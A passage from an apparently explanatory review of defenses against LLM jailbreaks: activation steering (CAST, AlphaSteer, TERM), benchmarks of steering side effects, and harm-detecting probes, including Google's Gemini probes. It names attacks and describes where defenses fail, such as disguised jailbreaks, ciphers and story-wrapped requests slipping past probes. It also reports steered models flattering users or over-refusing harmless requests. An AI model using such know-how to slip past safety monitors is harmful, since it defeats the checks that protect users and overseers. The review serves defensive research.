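These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, though. The harmful prompts were plain requests, so the paper reports no ASR. It compared the method with the unsteered model, the same vector applied to every prompt, and two safety-trained models for reference, but not with any other defense. It also didn't measure the quality of the answers to harmless prompts. It counted a response as a refusal if a classifier labeled it one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "violence" and "illegal", which could easily appear in a compliant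 answer to a harmful request.

Lee and colleagues designed CAST mainly to let operators program refusals, rather than to stop jailbreaks. Operators can combine conditions into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal advice. They can also invert the condition for health questions to create a health assistant that refuses everything else. This works better for topics that are very distinct from others, such as hate speech, than for legal advice.

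CAST can steer the model when it shouldn't, or fail to steer it when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic language and found that with a strict condition, even much stronger steering had little effect because most prompts didn't trigger it.

### AlphaSteer: a correction that vanishes on harmless requests

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the switch with a matrix that computes a different push for each activation. The push should be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones:

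h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes the part of h that it shares with harmless activations. The matrix Δ turns what is left into a push toward refusal, and λ sets its strength.

P comes from the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of all directions at right angles to every one of them. In the running example, the harmless activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a single line, so the null space is the line through (1, −1). The matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along that line is

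P = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the harmless activation (3, 3), Ph = (0, 0), so the correction is zero however large λ is. For the jailbreak at (3, 1), Ph = (1, −1). The defender then chooses Δ so that it turns (1, −1) into the refusal vector (4, −1), for example

Δ = [2, −2; −0.5, 0.5]

With λ = 0.4, the jailbreak moves to (4.6, 0.6) as before, and the model refuses. The harmless request at (3, 3), which ordinary steering had pushed over the line, stays where it was.

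The correction is also gradual, whereas CAST applies either the full correction or none. A harmless request at (3, 2.5), slightly off the line, gets a quarter of the refusal vector. With λ = 0.4, this moves it only to (3.4, 2.4), and the model still answers.

In a real model, harmless activations don't lie exactly on a line. Sheng and colleagues collect the last-token activations of many harmless prompts and compute how strongly they extend in each direction. They treat the smallest of these values as zero, and P keeps only the corresponding directions. They then use regression to find the matrix Δ that maps harmful activations as closely as possible to the refusal vector, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting. The regression has an exact solution, so Δ doesn't need to be trained iteratively.

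The correction for harmless requests is therefore small but not exactly zero, and the mathematics covers only requests that resemble the harmless sample. An unfamiliar kind of harmless request could still be pushed toward refusal. A more worrying problem for security is that a jailbreak whose activation fell among the harmless ones would get almost no correction.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven attacks built on 100 AdvBench questions: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, the role-play prompt AIM, Cipher (which encodes the request), ReNeLLM (which nests it in another task) and Jailbroken (a set of earlier tricks). GPT-4o judged the results. They report the share of attacks that fail, converted in the table to average attack success rate (ASR). Utility is the mean of four scores: the share of harmless XSTest questions answered, the win rate on AlpacaEval against the undefended model, and accuracy on two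 sets of mathematics problems.

| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Utility | Qwen2.5 7B: ASR | Utility | Gemma 2 9B: ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.1 | 79.4% | 77.6 | 75.3% | 63.8 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.1% | 64.0 | 52.9% | 63.9 | 56.1% | 53.4 |
| Surgical | 17.2% | 59.3 | 19.7% | 53.5 | 57.9% | 59.2 |
| CAST | 19.4% | 30.2 | 32.7% | 30.1 | 27.0% | 25.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 15.6% | 43.6 | 13.4% | 33.9 | 29.9% | 58.4 |
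| Refusal vector on everything | 0% | 29.1 | 0% | 19.7 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 67.3 | 2.7% | 75.9 | 1.8% | 62.4 |

(The printed averages for Llama don't all match the individual attacks, but the differences in the rows for the undefended model, CAST and AlphaSteer are under three points.)

The refusal vector alone blocks almost every request, so the difficulty is letting harmless ones through. AlphaSteer is slightly less secure but keeps almost all of the model's utility. Its weakest result is against the Cipher attack on Llama, where 37% of attacks still succeeded.

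CAST's low utility comes largely from mathematics, where it scored zero on both problem sets with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its condition misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. That's plausible, but six zeros could also mean the threshold was poorly set. Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to such settings, with useful thresholds between 0 and 0.1 in one model and between 0.4 and 0.6 in another.

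The test did not include attacks tuned against AlphaSteer. All three models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

### Vectors for categories and for single features

A defender can compute a separate vector for each category of harm, such as physical harm or hate speech. Bhattacharjee and colleagues pair harmful questions with harmless ones on the same topic and, within each category, take the difference between the two sets' average activations. In a second version, GPT-4 first checks which of the model's answers were unsafe, so that the unsafe average excludes prompts the model already refuses.

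On Llama 3 8B, the first version cut unsafe answers about physical harm from 80% to 0%, but steering also made the answers less helpful and less coherent (see the next section). On Llama 2 7B, unsafe answers in the same category fell only from 80% to 55%. These are the best results among the settings tried, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

Activation steering can also aim for a safe answer without forcing the model to refuse. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues developed this idea into SafeSteer, which uses category vectors to keep the response safe and on topic, in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*.

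Sparse autoencoders offer finer control. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. A defender can look for a feature that is active during refusals and turn it up, leaving the others alone. O'Brien and colleagues, whose work Bodin and colleagues cite, steer this way. However, training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that its reconstruction is never perfect, so some of the original activation is lost.

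### Steering while the model reasons or writes

Reasoning models give attackers more opportunities, because a jailbreak can take effect partway through the reasoning. In *SafeCompass*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) monitor the model's internal states as it reasons and steer only when the reasoning turns dangerous. They consider earlier methods, which insert safety phrases into the reasoning, a poor compromise between security and over-refusal. The paper's summary reports up to ten times fewer successful attacks, which is a best case rather than an average.

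Other 2026 methods for reasoning models decide earlier or steer more uniformly. *Chain of Risk* uses 20 safety principles, each with its own vector and average "safe" and "unsafe" activations. It compares the prompt with these averages before the model starts to reason. *Self-Guard* (2026) adds a safety instruction, records how the instruction shifts the activations, and amplifies that shift throughout. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also calls its method steering, but the method inserts the words "Wait, think safely" into the reasoning, which changes the text rather than the activations.

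Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use no refusal vector at all. Their method watches attention, the step in which a layer gives weights to earlier tokens and mixes their information into the current one. For K weights p that add up to 1, it computes

H = −(1/log K) × Σ p log p

H is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if all tokens get equal weight. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. TERM averages H over recent tokens, then subtracts the value it measured at the end of the prompt and a small margin. A positive result means attention has become more spread out than it was on the prompt. TERM rescales this signal and turns it into a running average C between 0 and 1, so a brief spike has little effect.

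C then determines how much of the layer's own work to keep. Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, and TERM multiplies the update for the most recent tokens by

ω = 1 − βC, but never less than −1

where β sets the sensitivity. If a layer receives (3, 1) and would pass on (4, 3), its update is (1, 2). With β = 2.5 and C = 0.6, ω is −0.5, and the layer passes on (2.5, 0) instead. A negative ω reverses the update.

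It isn't clear why this makes a model refuse. Dang and colleagues found afterward that TERM moved activations toward the refusal direction on GCG prompts and away from it on harmless XSTest prompts, but that doesn't explain why it works. Reversing updates seems essential. When they allowed TERM only to shrink updates, average ASR on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3% to 58%. Without the comparison to the prompt, TERM still stopped 94% of attacks but refused 78% of harmless requests.

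They tested the same three models as Sheng and colleagues and the same attacks, except that a multilingual attack replaced PAIR. Average ASR fell from 62% to 3% on Llama, from 59% to 2% on Qwen and from 70% to 11% on Gemma. Over-refusal on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, also fell, for example from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama. AlpacaEval win rates against the undefended models were between 49% and 52%, and the model kept 94% of its speed.

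The gains were much less consistent on other models. ASR fell from 55% to 13% on Qwen3 1.7B, but it fell only from 33% to 32% on Qwen3 8B. Qwen3.5 9B, which already resisted most of the attacks, went from 5% to 4%. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

TERM was compared with two decoding methods, ROSE and Self-CD, and five steering methods: Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical, InferAligner, CAST and AdaSteer. AdaSteer came closest to TERM, with an attack success rate of 8% on both Llama and Qwen and 14% on Gemma. The comparison did not include AlphaSteer. Mitra tested AlphaSteer and CAST, but has since said that the results behind that test are not supported.

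Three of these baselines also appear in Sheng and colleagues' study, so the two papers can be checked against each other. The table shows average ASR on Gemma 2 9B over seven attacks in each paper, six of which are the same.

| Defense | Sheng and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 56% | 58% |
| Surgical | 58% | 21% |
| CAST | 27% | 66% |

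CAST clearly outperforms Surgical in one study, and the result is clearly reversed in the other. Each team had to fit CAST's condition and strength itself, which could explain much of the gap. But this can't explain all the differences between the papers, because AIM succeeded against undefended Qwen2.5 7B 75% of the time in Sheng and colleagues' test and 8% of the time in Dang and colleagues'.

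## What else does steering change in a model?

Designers of steering methods usually measure one side effect, over-refusal. But later layers use a steered activation for everything they compute, so steering can also change how a model handles flattery, moral questions or plain facts. In 2026, three research groups looked for such changes by running the same tests on several steering methods.

### Measuring entanglement

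In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) use "entanglement" to mean a change in a behavior that the steering did not target. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B toward one goal at a time. The goals were to suppress refusal, reduce two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported answers) and reduce two kinds of bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering these behaviors as well as social behaviors, reasoning, honesty, moral judgment and political views.

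In their refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues steered models only away from refusing, as an attacker with access to a model's internals might. They left out steering toward refusal because earlier work had found that it makes a model refuse everything, and because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts. These results therefore show the side effects of removing refusals, and a defense that adds refusals might have different ones.

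They compared five methods. To suppress refusal, DIM computes a refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another, then deletes the part of each activation that lies along that direction. If the refusal direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). ACE resets that part to its average on harmless prompts instead of deleting it. CAA, PCA and LAT add a multiple of a direction to the activations, but differ in how they compute the direction and where they add it.

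The same example shows how entanglement could arise. Suppose the model represents reluctance to flatter as the direction (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the refusal direction. The activation (3, 1) has a reluctance of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. After DIM deletes the refusal part, the reluctance falls to 0.8. Siu and colleagues suspect that models pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so that concepts overlap in this way, but they did not test this hypothesis.

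They use two measures. For scores y between 0 and 1,

effectiveness = average of (y steered − y original) / (1 − y original), over the target datasets

entanglement = √[average of (y steered − y original)²], over all the other datasets

If steering raises a target score from 60% to 70%, it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 0.25. If it also changes three other scores by −30, 0 and +10 percentage points, its entanglement is √[(900 + 0 + 100)/3], or about 18 points. Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling out, but the result doesn't show which changes were harmful. When Siu and colleagues separated gains and losses, harmful changes made up 84% of the total.

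### Flattery, morality and politics

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

| Behavior affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
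| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The social behaviors are flattering the user, favoring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and posing as a friend. Each has its own test of about 110 prompts, and the score is the share of prompts on which the model does not show the behavior. In the worst case Siu and colleagues report, that share fell by 76 percentage points. That drop was extreme, but 99% of the average entanglement between refusal suppression and social behaviors was harmful. This may be partly because a model that no longer declines harmful requests also stops declining invitations to flatter someone or act as a friend.

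GPT-4o judged these answers, and it agrees only moderately well with human judges on such behaviors. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends, not precise measurements.

Suppressing refusal also lowered moral judgment scores by up to 26 percentage points on a set of 750 short ethical dilemmas, where the model is scored on whether it picks the answer the dataset labels as correct. The drop was severe on Llama but negligible on Qwen, so a model that answers harmful requests doesn't necessarily get worse at telling right from wrong. Honesty scores changed too, but only 30% of that change was harmful.

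Steering against hallucination shifted models' political views by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right, measured by the share of paired opinions on which the model prefers the left-leaning one. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right. In the standard runs, about two thirds of Llama's written answers to these questions were not among the choices offered, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave the two options. A shift in these probabilities may never appear in anything the model writes.

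Steering Llama toward better moral judgment raised its score by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods, ACE and CAA, also made the model more biased.

### Passing ordinary safety tests and failing under attack

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steer models to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish efficacy, whether the target behavior changes, from specificity, whether only that behavior changes. Specificity requires the model to keep its general abilities, still refuse harmful requests, and keep refusing them when an attacker adds a jailbreak. They call the last requirement robustness.

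They tested five methods on four models. They derived the vectors from 256 training examples and used a validation set to choose the strength that best separated compliance with harmless-looking requests from compliance with harmful ones. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts from public sources to make 2,500 attacks, and Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

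| Model | Harmless-looking requests answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84%; +4 to +10 | 97%; −10 to +1 | 55%; −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84%; +4 to +10 | 88%; −3 to +5 | 60%; −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68%; +16 to +32 | 95%; −8 to +1 | 92%; −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63%; +9 to +18 | 92%; +4 | 60%; −16 to −10 |

The results in the first two columns would mostly satisfy a developer, and general knowledge and mathematics scores also held up in nearly every case. But every method made every model less safe under jailbreaks. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers fell from 55% to 25%. Goyal and Daumé call this a 55% drop because they divide the 30-point fall by the original 55%. SteeringSafety reports side effects in percentage points instead.

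The smallest loss, five points on Qwen, came from SSV, a method that optimizes the vector directly. But SSV also cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62% to 33%.

In the previous section's example, a model refuses whenever the first number of an activation is above 4. Suppose that number is 6 for a plain harmful request, 4.5 for the prop-knife request, and 4.3 for a jailbreak that the model currently refuses. Steering subtracts 1 from each. The model now answers the prop-knife request, at 3.5, and still refuses the plain harmful request, at 5, so it passes the ordinary tests. But it also complies with the jailbreak, which has dropped to 3.3.

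Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this explanation in the activations, where harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. They plotted only two directions out of thousands, at a single layer, and did not test whether this closeness causes the failures.

Including refused harmful requests among the examples that define the vector barely helped. With the ordinary subtraction method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points under jailbreaks whether or not the examples included such requests. The Surgical method, which Goyal and Daumé call PartialOR, is meant to remove only mistaken refusals. With this method, that model still lost 25 points, and the others lost between 9 and 12.

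They found the same pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. With no text, accuracy stayed about the same. With an irrelevant text, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about 1994, Qwen's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the method.

### One fixed strength for every condition

A developer who deploys steering can't choose a new strength for every prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore pick one strength for each method on held-out data and keep it for all later tests. Each method must then pass three checks, which they call gates: change the target behavior on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes. The changes include giving the model a role, rewording the prompt template, translating the text,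 encoding it and supplying few examples.

The questions are all multiple choice and cover eight behaviors, including refusal and hallucination. The table shows how often four of the models chose the desired answer before any stress. ITI is a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, and TopPC is a variant of PCA.

| Method | Hallucination: Llama 2 7B | Hallucination: Gemma 7B | Refusal: Llama 2 7B | Refusal: Llama 2 13B | Refusal: Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal: Gemma 7B |
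|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 72% | 66% | 68% | 74% | 32% |
| CAA | 84% | 88% | 78% | 76% | 82% | 54% |
| ITI | 88% | 78% | 82% | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| PCA | 28% | 72% | 62% | 64% | 76% | 42% |
| TopPC | 28% | 74% | 60% | 64% | 76% | 44% |

Even before the stress tests, PCA and TopPC cause problems on Llama 2 7B, where they halve the hallucination score and slightly lower the refusal score. They also reduce general abilities more than CAA, which often has little effect on those abilities in the Llama models.

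CAA works better on ordinary prompts but is sensitive to wording. On the hallucination test with Llama 2 7B, it raised APC, a second score for choosing the desired answer, from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role to the prompt lowered the steered score to 0.67, and rewording the template lowered it to 0.72. The role therefore removed more than half of CAA's gain, unless it would have lowered the unsteered model's score too. On Gemma 7B, the same two changes lowered CAA's score from 0.80 to 0.75 and 0.78, respectively. Qwen's score rose slightly with both changes, but CAA had improved it little before them.

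Ding and colleagues also report that encoded text and a shortage of examples make steering much less reliable. Their explanation is that many vectors work only with particular prompts and do not shift the model's internal state in a consistent direction. The refusal results come from multiple-choice questions, though, so they don't show how often a steered model would write a harmful answer.

### Method, strength or layer?

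All three affect the result, and few of the comparisons change only one. Siu and colleagues searched layers between about a quarter and four fifths of the way through each model. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried whole numbers from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then repeated the search without this filter.

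Some pairs of settings come close to a controlled test. When PCA targeted contradictions of a supplied text in Llama, it used layer 14 both with and without the filter. Without the filter, its strength rose from 1 to 3 and its validation score from 49% to 66%. However, stronger steering also increases entanglement. Across methods, removing the filter often more than doubled it for refusal and hallucination steering.

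DIM has no strength setting, so its results show the effect of the layer more clearly. On Gemma, taking DIM's vector from layer 12 instead of layer 6 raised the score on the same kind of hallucination from 40% to 52%.

The method matters too. When Siu and colleagues targeted unsupported factual claims on Llama, CAA and PCA used the same strength at neighboring layers in the search, 16 and 14. Both improved factual accuracy by a similar amount. But PCA also reduced contradictions of supplied text, while CAA increased them. (CAA adds its vector only to the tokens after the user's instruction, and PCA adds its vector everywhere, so the direction may not be the only cause.)

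A method can also look weak because its settings were restricted. With the filter, LAT made Llama comply with only 1.2% of the harmful validation prompts. Without it, the search chose a different layer and strength, and compliance rose to 57.8%. For PCA, removing the filter raised compliance from 6.6% to 52.4%.

One way to limit these side effects is to steer only when necessary. Siu and colleagues added a condition like CAST's to all five methods. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to the filtered level. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added little entanglement. It did poorly on bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition, so the vector was added when it shouldn't have been. A condition also doesn't prevent side effects once the vector is applied.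 Conditional steering against hallucination still left Llama partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgment.

AlphaSteer's null-space design barely changes how a model handles harmless requests. However, its own utility tests did not cover flattery or moral judgment, and none of these three benchmarks includes AlphaSteer.

Goyal and Daumé's plots support the concern that AlphaSteer would barely correct a well-disguised jailbreak. But the low success rates of attacks on AlphaSteer suggest that its matrix detects differences that aren't visible in a two-dimensional plot. Goyal and Daumé warn that methods tuned on known jailbreaks may not work on new ones.

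### Can steering methods be ranked?

No steering method is best across all models and goals. Siu and colleagues rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. ACE has the best ratio for suppressing refusal on all three main models, which is the most consistent result in the benchmark. For hallucination, CAA has the best ratio on Gemma (though barely above zero), PCA on Llama and ACE on Qwen. For bias, LAT is best on Gemma and Qwen, and DIM on Llama. A method that has little effect on anything can still have a high ratio. LAT's ratio for bias on Qwen is 8.4, although no successful bias intervention reached 20% effectiveness.

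Rankings may be more consistent within one model family. LAT had the best ratio for bias on Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But DIM's ratio on the same task went from −2.8 on the smallest model to 6.9 on the largest, so even within a family, results on a small model don't reliably predict how well a particular method will do on a larger one.

The other two benchmarks have no consistent winner either. Goyal and Daumé's linear-probe vector caused the largest loss of jailbreak resistance on Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest on Llama 3.2 3B. In Ding and colleagues' refusal test, CAA beat ITI by six points on Qwen but lost to it by 20 on Gemma. In SteeringSafety, PCA was one of the better methods against hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B, but in FaithSteer-BENCH it did far worse than no steering on Llama 2 7B. These last two results don't contradict each other, because the model versions,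 questions and answer formats all differ, but one can't be predicted from the other. The largest model in any of the three studies has 13 billion parameters.

None of the three studies compares steering with a guard model, a text filter or a safety prompt. Siu et al. and Goyal and Daumé each use a version of Llama Guard, but only as a judge. Goyal and Daumé use their linear probe to get a steering direction, not to detect harmful requests.

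## How do probes detect harm in a model's activations?

A probe computes a score from a model's activations without changing them, so it doesn't cause the side effects that steering does. The developer decides what a high score triggers, such as a refusal, an early end to the answer, or a slower, more careful check.

### Building a linear probe

The simplest type is the linear probe. A developer collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, runs the model on each, and records the activation h of the last token at one layer. The probe turns h into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

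p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, finds the w and b that give the smallest average penalty over the labeled examples. The penalty is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For example, the penalty for a harmful prompt is 0.02 when p = 0.98 and 1.31 when p = 0.27.

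In the steering example, the harmful prompts had activations (5, 0) and (7, 2), and the harmless ones had (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Suppose training gives w = (1, −1) and b = −1. Then w·h + b is 4 for both harmful prompts, which gives p = 0.98, and −1 for all three harmless ones, which gives p = 0.27. For the jailbreak at (3, 1), w·h + b is 1 and p = 0.73. If the developer flags every prompt with p above 0.5, the probe catches the jailbreak and leaves (3, 3) alone, which no fixed amount of steering could do.

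There is no formula for choosing the best layer to probe either. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read a layer halfway through Google's model. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, join the activations of all layers into one vector. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and a feed-forward network, to a running total called the residual stream. Most probes read this total, but He, Sel and colleagues found that reading the feed-forward outputs instead improved their main measure on chemistry questions by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model.

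A probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the eight-billion-parameter model it monitors needs roughly 16 billion. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. A guard model as capable as the main model, by contrast, could double the cost of serving a request.

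### Thresholds and AUROC

The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught (the true positive rate, or TPR) against the share of harmless prompts flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR) at every possible threshold.

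AUROC also equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (a tie counts as half). Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful prompt at a low FPR. For example, if 3% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.97, but the probe catches nothing at a 1% FPR. Many studies therefore also report the TPR at 1% FPR. He et al. mainly use log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to the low-FPR end of the curve.

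### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9%, are harmful.

In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful,

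share of alarms that are correct = r × TPR / [r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR]

Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise this share to 49%, while catching every harmful request at an FPR of 1% would barely change it. A developer who wants to block requests automatically would therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching a few more harmful requests.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. Flagging a harmless prompt about cybersecurity counts less than either, because they consider occasional mistakes on such prompts acceptable.

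### Reading the prompt or the answer

A probe that reads the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything. A probe that reads the answer can, like an output guard, catch harmful answers to disguised requests, and it doesn't have to wait for the finished text. But it must score each new token without seeing what follows, and if the answer is streamed to the user, some harmful text may appear before the probe flags it.

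In both cases, the text can run to thousands of tokens, and the probe must combine, or pool, their scores. Suppose most harmless tokens score −1 before σ is applied, and the system raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0. One text has 1,000 tokens, including a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 5 each. Another has 1,000 tokens and is entirely harmless, but one token is an alarming word that also scores 5.

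| How the probe pools the scores | Text with a harmful passage | Harmless text with one alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average over ten tokens in a row | 5 | −0.4 |

The average misses the harmful passage and the maximum flags the harmless text, so only the rolling average classifies both correctly. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token, but in a very long text, thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh a short harmful passage.

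### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The training set had 3,175 examples, all short prompts or short conversations. The tests included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or between stretches of code.

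They compared simple linear probes, attention probes and several new designs with Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows some of the error rates. The probe they selected for further experiments combines attention with a rolling average over ten tokens.

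| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
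| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 21.93% |

The two simplest pooling methods fail on long prompts, as in the invented example. Averaging misses nearly every long attack, and taking the maximum flags almost half of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoids both problems without being trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources.

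Flash and Pro outperform every probe in the paper's results, although the paper states that one of the probes outperforms all the language models. The probes' performance is still strong, since they come close to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost. The selected probe misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, perhaps because the training set had only 41 such attacks. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

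Another test used stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote around each harmful request. The selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues call this set adaptive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't revise the stories in response to the probe. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

He and colleagues score the conversation token by token as the model writes its answer. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a harmless conversation between experts can contain the same terms as a dangerous one. They start from SWiM, the probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which the next section covers. SWiM averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at each step. In training, it gives most of the weight to the highest of these averages, so a few technical terms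 can decide the result.

Their own method, SC-TopK, gives equal weight to the eight highest window averages. For harmless examples, it also adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious passages vary widely, which discourages isolated spikes. However, the windows overlap, so one extreme token appears in 16 of them and could account for all eight averages, which means they aren't independent evidence.

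The biology tests combined about 7,000 red-teaming attacks with 11,000 harmless chats and a private set of biology conversations. For chemistry, the researchers trained the probes on synthetic questions and tested them on red-teaming prompts and harmless questions from public science datasets. They compared SC-TopK with SWiM and four other probes, including Kramár and colleagues' rolling design, on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with eight or nine billion parameters.

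SC-TopK did best on the biology tests. The paper's main claim is a 35.55% improvement in TPR at 1% FPR, though it is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. The gains over SWiM in chemistry look less certain. They are 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points of log-space AUROC on the three models in the main comparison, but 2.8, 2.8 and 1.7 in a breakdown of the method's components. On Llama, results varied between runs by about as much as the gain.

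They also fine-tuned a language model as a classifier. On Llama, the classifier scored about the same as the SC-TopK probe in biology (82.4% against 82.2%), lower in chemistry (66.4% against 76.3%) and higher on a general set of high-stakes conversations (74.0% against 66.5%). The general conversations were about a tenth as long and had looser labels, which He and colleagues think made sustained intent harder to detect. The probe has 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning added 90 million for the classifier.

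A further experiment shows that a probe's performance depends on whether the model can decode the text. When attackers wrote in ciphers that Llama couldn't decode, the probe's AUROC was about 60%, close to chance. After fine-tuning enabled Llama to decode the ciphers, the same probe's AUROC rose to as much as 98.85% without retraining.

### SafeProbing: testing how well a disclaimer fits

Models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a warning that the content is illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeProbing, a detector based on this behavior. Despite its name, SafeProbing uses the probabilities of the next tokens rather than the model's activations.

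At a random 20% of the steps in an answer, the software takes the text so far, adds the words "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees this addition. The measure is the average loss over the m tokens of the continuation:

L = −(1/m) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ)

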